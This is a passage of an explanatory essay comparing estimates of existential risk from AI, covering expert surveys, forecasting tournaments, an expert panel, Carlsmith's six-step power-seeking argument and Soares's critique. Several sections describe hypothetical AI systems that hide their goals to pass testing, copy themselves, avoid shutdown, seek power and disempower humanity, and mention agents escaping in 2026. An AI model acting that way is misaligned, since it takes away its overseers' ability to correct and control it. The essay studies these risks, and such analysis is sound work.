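Forecasts of when AI will arrive are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In 2023 researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, that they don't know why the gap is so large. They also found that people gave later dates when asked how likely AI was by a given year than when asked in what year it would reach a given probability. The date for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away when people were given years, and 17 years away when they were given probabilities.

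AI Impacts regards the extinction result as robust because every version of the question produced a median of at least 5 percent. This is reasonable as a claim about rough size, since rewording changed the typical answer by a factor of about two, which is much smaller than the gap between these estimates and the failure rates engineers accept. But the effect of rewording is as large as the rise in the median from 2023 to 2024, so a difference between 5 and 10 percent means little unless the questions were identical.

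### How much thought lies behind the answers

Respondents who had at most discussed the subject a few times gave the same median as everyone else, which suggests that the survey was not biased towards safety enthusiasts. But many of the estimates are probably first impressions, since these respondents had little familiarity with the subject and the whole survey, of which extinction is only a part, takes about 15 minutes.

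Other answers from 2024 suggest that respondents weren't firmly committed to their estimates. About half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similar outcome. But only 46 percent thought that powerful AI with badly set goals deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years, while 83 percent thought so of AI making false information easier to spread. Someone who seriously believed there was a 10 percent chance of human extinction would surely be at least substantially concerned about it. The two questions aren't quite comparable, since the extinction question has no thirty-year limit and respondents may expect the danger to come later or by another route. Similarly, when O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main worry, only 3 percent named existential risk, Portfolio reports.

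Another possibility is that people say 5 percent when they mean something far smaller. Few researchers have practice in putting probabilities on rare events, and someone who thinks extinction very unlikely might pick 5 because it sounds low, when on reflection they would say one in a million. This could well undermine the median from 2023. It does less damage to the mean. In 2024, 26 percent of respondents gave at least 25 percent, and another 25 percent gave between 10 and 25. If everyone who answered below 10 percent really meant zero, the mean would still be at least

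(0.26 × 25%) + (0.25 × 10%) = 9%.

People may of course have overstated the higher figures too, but nobody says 25 percent as a polite way of saying never.

Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured how familiar 111 AI experts were with the arguments about existential risk. While 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to stay switched on and gather resources. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this one. People who think the risk is high can argue that sceptics haven't heard the case. Sceptics can reply that people who are already frightened look for reasons to be, while others have little reason to read about the subject. Field questioned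 each person only once, so the survey can't show which explanation is right.

### Knowing AI and knowing the future

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents' expertise in AI research doesn't make them good at predicting how AI will affect the world. The respondents may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of relevant non-technical factors, such as politics. In a discussion of the 2023 results reproduced as *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader found it hard to believe that so broad a group were all experts. Another replied that "expert" only meant someone who publishes in the top venues, and didn't imply any special knowledge of risk.

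The expected date of high-level machine intelligence barely changed between the survey's 2016 and 2022 rounds, moving from 2061 to 2060. It then moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months before the next round, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The researchers either missed something important before 2022 or overreacted in 2023, which gives some reason for caution about their forecasts, although revising a forecast after surprising news is better than refusing to.

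Grace doesn't claim the figures are reliable forecasts. AI Impacts calls them rough estimates and says the best response is often urgent further study of the problem rather than action on the exact numbers. She gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows this is false. Governments also have to act on some view of the future whether or not they ask anyone, and she thinks many fairly well-informed guesses are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

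The first reason is sound because it requires only that researchers answered honestly. The second depends on who else is available to ask. Superforecasters, who have a proven record in scored tournaments, give much lower estimates of extinction risk from AI than AI researchers do. They know less about AI, but the question also involves other subjects.

### Smaller and more selective samples

Smaller surveys show that the answer depends heavily on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend that year's Summit on Existential Security estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The guests were leaders and prominent thinkers in the AI safety and existential-risk communities. Their median estimate was 25 percent and their mean 34 percent. Unlike most AI researchers, they have spent years on the question, so the objection about first impressions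 doesn't apply. But people join these communities because they think the risk is high, and the organisers left out anyone who didn't agree to share their answers publicly. The survey shows what committed people think, but it is nearly useless as evidence of how many AI experts agree with them.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people attending an event at Harvard University answered a version of the survey's general question. Before the event began, their mean estimate was 50.5 percent and their median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band, compared with a median of 5 percent among AI researchers in 2023.

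The Harvard researchers attribute the difference mainly to who attends, since people who go to an event about AI and extinction are likely to be worried already. The questions also differed. Harvard respondents chose from a set of ranges instead of writing a number, and their question had an added phrase in brackets with the word "unimpeded". If this asked them to assume that nobody slows AI down, it would raise their estimates, just as Christiano considers a takeover much more likely if nobody tries to prevent it. The Harvard survey also took place more than two years later, and AI had improved a great deal by then.

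Interviews with employees of AI companies are open to the same doubt. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that, after Coxon resigned, the non-profit Palisade Research published twelve conversations with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to accept, and that safety team members are over-represented.

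The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, in one of the few polls taken after the September alarm. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn of the biggest AI risk"), 30.4 percent thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 percent thought it somewhat plausible. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities of extinction. Someone who gives extinction a 2 percent chance might well call the risk both plausible and major, so the poll can't show whether estimates have risen since 2024. Nearly half of the researchers expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

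### Asking the AI systems

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word. Each model answered five times at every available setting for how long it reasons before answering. The median estimate was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of the models' estimates ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. The researchers' answers in 2023 varied about five times as much.

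Kauk argues that the 241 answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Developers train their models on human writing that may well include this very question and published answers to it. In 18 percent of cases, the explanation given with the estimate mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Developers also adjust how their models respond after the initial training, which could push the answers closer together. If the models mostly reproduce an average of what people have written, adding their 10 percent to the researchers' figures counts the researchers twice, much as averaging Hinton with LeCun may count LeCun twice. The narrow spread would then come from shared sources rather than better knowledge, and people who consult a chatbot could wrongly conclude that human experts agree.

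Some of the results don't fit simple averaging as well. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising for a typical model from 7.0 percent at the lowest prices to 13.2 percent at the highest. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimate but raised the upper end of the range the models gave. Kauk considers whether more capable systems might be drawing on some knowledge of what they can do, but he doesn't think his data show this, partly because price is an imperfect measure of capability. He also used only one prompt, in English, and he stresses that a model's output isn't a belief. One way to test the averaging explanation would be to train a model without any published estimates of the risk and see whether it still gives about 10 percent.

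## What forecasting tournaments and expert panels found

Grace's survey took respondents about 15 minutes and had no penalty for wrong answers, whereas a forecasting tournament gives people months to think and rewards them for accuracy. The largest tournament on threats to humanity was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts predate the recent boom in AI.

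### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants. A little over half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages. They also wrote down their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. The organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would bring the two groups to similar answers.

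Forecasts about 2100 are hard to reward because the outcome will be known too late to pay the forecasters, and if it is extinction, no one will be alive to be paid. For questions beyond 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and their scores depended on how accurate these predictions were. Suppose a participant puts extinction from AI at 5 percent and guesses that the median superforecaster will say 1 percent and the median expert 4 percent. If the actual medians are 0.38 and 3 percent, her score depends on how far off those two guesses were, and her own 5 percent doesn't affect it.

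Reciprocal scoring asks people to predict what careful forecasters will conclude, on the idea that they have to work through the evidence themselves to do so. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Forecasters who used the method were as accurate as forecasters who predicted outcomes that the researchers could check, and both groups did better than a control group. The experiment needed questions with known answers, so it can't show whether the method works for events eighty years away.

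A high score may also reflect knowledge of one's colleagues rather than of the world. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. This matters because the best scorers gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 percent for superforecasters and 0.24 percent for experts, although only five experts scored that high.

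### Experts and superforecasters compared

The tournament counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction, which is slightly broader than the death of all humans. The table gives Hadshar's medians for disasters caused by AI.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
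| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. For extinction by 2030, it is 200 times as high, although both estimates are tiny.

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4 percent for nuclear weapons and 2.13 percent for AI. For extinction they reversed the order, with 0.38 percent for AI and 0.074 percent for nuclear weapons. The blogger Scott Alexander suggests in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that this is because people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive the blasts of a nuclear war, while an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. Some superforecasters doubted that an AI would do this,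 because killing people in very remote places would take a lot of effort for little gain.

Part of the gap may come from who took part. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* points out that 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement have long regarded AI as a leading threat to humanity. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the fraction of participants he dealt with.

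Another part of the difference between the experts' 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent may come from how people use small numbers. When the institute put extinction questions to the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in a million", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee, replying to a reader, said the effect was probably weaker in the tournament, because the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. If it was weaker still for superforecasters, some of the difference would reflect how people use numbers and not what they believe about AI. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says researchers don't know how to get good forecasts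 of improbable events, so the figures could be too high or too low.

### Why the debate changed so few minds

Four months of discussion hardly moved either side. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

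The first of those findings doesn't necessarily reflect a mistake. Someone who expects superintelligence around 2045 and thinks it will probably kill everyone should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is harder to excuse because it is a mistake about other people's views.

The discussion also had practical problems. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread it too thinly over 59 questions, a few of which mattered far more than the rest. Another participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. The tournament is therefore only weak evidence that people can't persuade each other about AI.

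### The follow-up with sceptics and worried experts

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and more support. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*) recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. They also recruited eleven people they expected to put the risk above 10 percent, starting with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Pairs from opposite sides held video calls and had to summarise each other's arguments.

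Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The study defined this as extinction or a collapse so deep that the population stays below one million, or the world economy below one trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. The median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among sceptics and fell from 25 to 20 percent among worried participants. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public starting to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

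Rosenberg and colleagues found that the worried group and the sceptics understood each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between them. They then looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups closer. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, that an AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if METR found this, and the worried group would worry somewhat less if there was no such finding by then. But they calculated that learning whether METR had found this would narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

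The effect is so small because the sceptics didn't expect to see the evidence. According to Karger, they gave the METR finding about a 1 percent chance, and it would raise their estimate from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. A consistent sceptic who learned in 2030 that it had never happened would then move to

(0.1% − 0.01 × 1%) ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.09%,

which is almost no change. A single surprising event could therefore move the sceptics tenfold, but they were nearly sure it wouldn't occur. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the sort of real-world demonstration they said would count with them, though a break-in is a long way from an AI that can sustain itself and avoid shutdown.

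Despite their different headline figures, the two sides largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95 percent of economically important areas, and the median worried participant gave 88 percent. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

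The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the worried group put it at 40 percent. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population, or a drop in people's well-being to below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' 30 percent is higher than their earlier 0.12 percent partly because the period is longer and partly because the event is broader, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

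The two groups still disagreed when the question allowed for survivors. The sceptics gave a 1 percent chance that more than 60 percent of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, and the worried group gave 32 percent. The remaining difference seems to come from how each side reasons about unprecedented events. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both are comparisons with the past, and counting past cases can't show which one is right for AI. Because the researchers picked people for their opposing views, the study helps explain why the two camps disagree but doesn't show how many experts belong to each.

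The sceptics gave low figures but did not advise ignoring the problem. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. Hadshar reports that when the institute asked participants in the 2022 tournament how they would divide an extra 10,000 dollars among efforts to prevent different global disasters, superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI. When the sum was 50 billion dollars and nobody else was spending anything, the superforecasters' final answers gave the largest share to nuclear weapons. They probably thought AI was underfunded relative to its risk, but not the biggest danger.

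### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants wasn't statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but the typical individual did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change or a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal.

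Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on four tests.

| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
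| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected an AI to win gold at the Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, both too late. On green technology, both groups overestimated progress. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This may partly explain why the overall scores were so close.

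The experts' greater accuracy on AI is little evidence that they are also right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk. Four AI tests are also a small sample, and surprises on them are correlated when systems improve together.

Faster AI progress gives superforecasters a reason to raise their estimates, and a survey after the tournament suggests by how much. Among respondents, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent, or 1 percent if human-level AI arrived by 2070. Under the same assumption, the experts' figure rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. The experts' figure was still six times as high as the superforecasters' because most of the dispute is about what human-level AI would do.

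Waiting will not settle it either. Suppose somebody thinks in 2022 that the experts' 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent are equally likely to be the right figure. If humanity survives to 2100, their confidence in the experts should become

0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 0.9962) ≈ 0.493,

or 49.3 percent instead of 50. Survival is almost as likely under one figure as under the other, so it says very little about which was better. Questions that resolve in 2030 will be more useful because the groups gave different answers to things that could really happen. For example, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts 9 percent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that human-level AI exists.

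### The expert panel of 2026

The institute now also surveys experts repeatedly to track how their views change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the questions too. The ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about major risks.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the panel's median probabilities of catastrophes under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

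| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimated risk is more than twelve times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress by 2030, and five times as high by 2050 and by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow. Some said that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it.

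Conditional figures help with the problem King described, that a single number doesn't show whether people disagree about AI's progress or about its danger. With the table, readers can supply their own view of the pace. In 2025 the panel's forecasts had given a share of 23 percent to the rapid scenario and 28 percent to the slow one, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which leaves 49 percent for a moderate scenario in between. These are predictions of how many panel members will choose each scenario as the best match in 2030, and the institute corrected its report after critics objected that it had presented them as probabilities. As rough weights, they put the overall risk by 2100 between

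(0.28 × 2%) + (0.49 × 2%) + (0.23 × 10%) ≈ 4%

if the moderate world is as safe as the slow one, and

(0.28 × 2%) + (0.49 × 10%) + (0.23 × 10%) ≈ 8%

if it is as dangerous as the rapid one. A reader who is convinced by 2026 that progress is rapid can ignore these weights and use 10 percent. The design also has a part that people can check, because by the end of 2030 it should be fairly clear which world we are in.

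The fivefold difference doesn't measure how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk. AI might advance slowly because governments hold it back or because the technology turns out to be harder than expected, and the risk later in the century could differ between those cases. But in their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that speed itself adds risk by leaving less time for laws and institutions to adapt.

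Experts in the 2022 tournament gave an unconditional 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The panel's figures are lower, even though AI improved greatly in the meantime, most likely because the institute asked a different mix of people. This makes it hard to read the two results as a trend. Repeated rounds with the same panel will have less of this problem.

Respondents thought smaller disasters were far more likely than extinction. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause 100 billion dollars in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Superforecasters were therefore no less worried than experts about AI accidents in general, and their low extinction estimates reflect doubts about the scale of the harm. If such an event did happen, both groups saw a 25 percent chance that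 it would be by 2031 and a 50 percent chance that it would be by 2035. The most commonly expected events were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

Experts and superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave about a 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The median forecast for losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2031 was $70 billion if progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow, up from about $21 billion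 in 2025.

### A lower bar for catastrophe

Another recent study produced much higher percentages because it counted much smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. A "catastrophic" outcome meant, for example, more than one million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or damage to civilisation that is hard to count, such as the global collapse of democracy.

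The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of reaching that level if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The highest estimate was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical safeguards in place, the estimates for five risks remained above 10 percent, and all 24 remained above 5 percent.

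These figures don't conflict with the panel's 0.08 to 1 percent for 2030. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths, and a financial crash could meet that study's definition without killing anyone. The panel's question about smaller disasters is a better comparison. A 62 percent chance of such a disaster by 2050, with a one in four chance that it comes by 2031 if it happens, implies about 16 percent by 2031. That is close to the Delphi figures for the worst risks, although the panel's threshold was only 50 deaths. Using means rather than medians and including harms that are hard to count probably raised the Delphi figures. The 24 risks shouldn't be added together, because one disaster could fall into several categories.

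Saeri and colleagues say in their introduction that the tournament's forecasters estimated roughly a 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI this century. The 3 percent figure was the median estimate of 29 AI experts, while the tournament's 88 superforecasters estimated 0.38 percent.

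## How a single probability is built and how several are combined

There is no standard method for calculating p(doom). Some people start from intuition and adjust it for what their colleagues think. Others multiply the probabilities of each step in a chain, or start from how often comparable events have happened.

### Intuition adjusted for colleagues

Hinton adjusted his intuition when he lowered his own figure of more than 50 percent to allow for less worried colleagues. This makes sense if they are as well informed as he is, since he then has no particular reason to think that the mistake is theirs. The hard part is deciding how far to move. Suppose Hinton's own figure is exactly 50 percent and his colleagues all say 1 percent. If he counts his own opinion as two votes and theirs as five, he gets

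(2 × 50% + 5 × 1%) ÷ 7 = 15%,

which is the middle of his public range. If he trusted both sides equally, he would get 25.5 percent. These votes are invented, but anyone who adjusts for colleagues has to weigh their opinions somehow, and evidence about AI doesn't settle how much each colleague's opinion is worth.

### Carlsmith's chain of steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first released in April 2021, Joseph Carlsmith of the foundation Open Philanthropy split the risk into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened. The steps concern what he calls APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

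| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power against their makers' wishes but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over 1 trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
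| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 percent. This is an estimate for disempowerment rather than extinction, and it leaves out disasters in which people misuse AI that obeys them.

Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure. He put the third step at only 40 percent, partly because he expected testing to expose many dangerous systems before release. A system that hid its goals could get through, but he thought this would require a fairly specific set of incentives. On the fifth step, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of losing control of the world, though he still thought things would look dire by then.

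In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent, but he gave no new figures for the six steps. Faster progress in AI probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because even if the first two steps were certain, his original figures for the other four would give only 9.9 percent. He had probably become more worried about the later steps as well.

Small changes to the steps make a large difference to the product. If every factor rises by 0.1, with a cap of 1, the answer becomes

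0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 ≈ 0.127,

or 12.7 percent, about two and a half times the original. If every factor falls by 0.1, the answer is 1.6 percent. Few people can reliably tell 40 percent confidence from 50 on questions like these, so someone could honestly reach either figure. Carlsmith found the same instability when he tested his own numbers. Low and high guesses for the steps gave results from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

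### Too many steps

Nate Soares (2021) thought Carlsmith's estimate was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he worked from a three-step version of the estimate in Carlsmith's appendix.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 85% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 35% | 95% |
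| Dangerous systems disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 5% | 77% |

The table shows where Carlsmith and Soares disagree, which their overall figures alone would not show. They differ only modestly on whether the technology will arrive, but Soares thinks the last step is almost five times as likely as Carlsmith does. Part of this gap may come from definitions, because Soares had a somewhat different kind of dangerous AI in mind.

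Soares also objected to the method because people who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each step something near 50 percent, so the product depends mostly on the number of steps. Three such steps give 12.5 percent, and six give about 1.6 percent. Critics call this the multi-stage fallacy. Dividing a step in two shouldn't change the answer, so someone who gives a step 40 percent should give its two halves about 63 percent each. If they give each half 50 percent instead, the step's probability drops to 25 percent.

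Carlsmith replied that some outcomes really do require many things to happen, so multiplying their probabilities should give a tiny number. His example was a man winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats him. Carlsmith's three-step version also gave about 5 percent, which suggests that the number of steps didn't determine his answer. However, he acknowledged that he had become used to thinking in six steps, so the shorter version was not an independent check. Soares did the reverse, expanding his own three-step estimate to six steps. His figure fell from 77 percent to 69 percent, a change far smaller than the gap between him and Carlsmith.

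The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in a passage quoted by Farnam Street, describes a bias in the other direction, in which people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen because they start from the probability of a single step and don't adjust enough. Six steps with a 90 percent chance each have only a 53 percent chance of all happening, but an intuitive guess would probably stay closer to 90. Writing out the steps guards against this mistake, even if it encourages the one Soares describes.

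### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying is correct even if the steps influence each other, as long as each probability takes the earlier steps into account. That is hard to do by imagination. Suppose a disaster needs three steps, and each has a 20 percent chance if governments are competent and an 80 percent chance if they aren't. Someone who thinks competence is a coin toss would give each step 50 percent on its own, and the product would be 12.5 percent. The correct answer is

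(0.5 × 0.2³) + (0.5 × 0.8³) = 0.26,

or 26 percent. After the first step happens, governments are probably incompetent, so the second step deserves 68 percent and the third 76.

Soares thinks a common cause probably links the steps in Carlsmith's argument, so the later steps should have much higher probabilities. Carlsmith accepted the principle and suggested possible causes such as a sudden jump in AI abilities or a generally incompetent civilisation. But he saw no obvious link between how hard it is to make AI safe and how soon powerful AI arrives.

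Field's 2025 survey of 111 experts gives some support to Soares. Experts who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could always switch it off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Another group held roughly the opposite beliefs. A correlation between opinions doesn't prove that the events are linked. But anyone who is unsure which group is right should raise their estimates for the later steps if the early ones happen, because that would be evidence for the worried group.

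### Routes that the chain leaves out

Carlsmith described his 5 percent as a lower bound. Researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity without any strong incentive, for example, or somebody might release one by accident. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts his model with a later one by Soares, in which any one of several conditions is enough to cause a catastrophe. Four independent routes with a 20 percent chance each would give

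1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59,

or 59 percent. The total would be lower if the same failures lay behind all four, since the routes would then tend to occur together.

Soares also pointed out that survival can be written as a chain. Suppose humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community, and these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent. Multiplying them gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Soares offered this as an illustration, not as his own estimate. Carlsmith found it helpful but objected that humanity might survive without all three, for example if a competent community solved the problem in ten years. The same objection applies to any chain, whether it ends in disaster or survival, if the outcome could still happen with one step missing.

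*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the risk into permanent disasters that come with a civilisation-wide catastrophe and those that don't, such as a gradual loss of human control, and adds the two probabilities. It rejects using one chain of multiplied probabilities for every route. Lena, the invented expert, gives a 10 percent chance to a takeover in which more than a tenth of humanity dies and 10 percent to one in which people live on under the AI's rule. A chain that required mass death would leave out the second scenario, which is half of her 20 percent total.

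Component probabilities can also be worked out backwards from a total. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes experts' overall figures from a list on the website of the campaign group PauseAI and adds four component probabilities to go with them. It describes these components as "rough numerical guesses vaguely linked to the experts' narratives". They are useful for exploring scenarios, but they aren't evidence for the totals, because the totals helped to determine them.

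### Comparing AI with past events

The third approach uses reference classes, which are groups of similar past events. A forecaster finds how often the outcome happened in the group and adjusts from there. Superhuman AI has no exact precedent, so Freitas-Groff collected many loose ones in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. The starting estimates for human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the class and how it was measured.

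One reference class is the arrival of a more intelligent species. About half of the world's species of very large animals went extinct shortly after humans reached them, so if humans are the right comparison for superintelligence, the starting probability of extinction is 50 percent. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of the other seven has wiped out another species. The average is 6.25 percent over all eight great apes and 0.11 percent over about 450 species of primate.

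The same extinctions therefore give figures that differ by a factor of 450, depending on whether chimpanzees count as a case of superior intelligence that did little harm. One reason to count them is Carlsmith's point, quoted by Freitas-Groff, that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Someone could reply that only humans crossed the threshold that matters, and that a superintelligence would be far beyond it.

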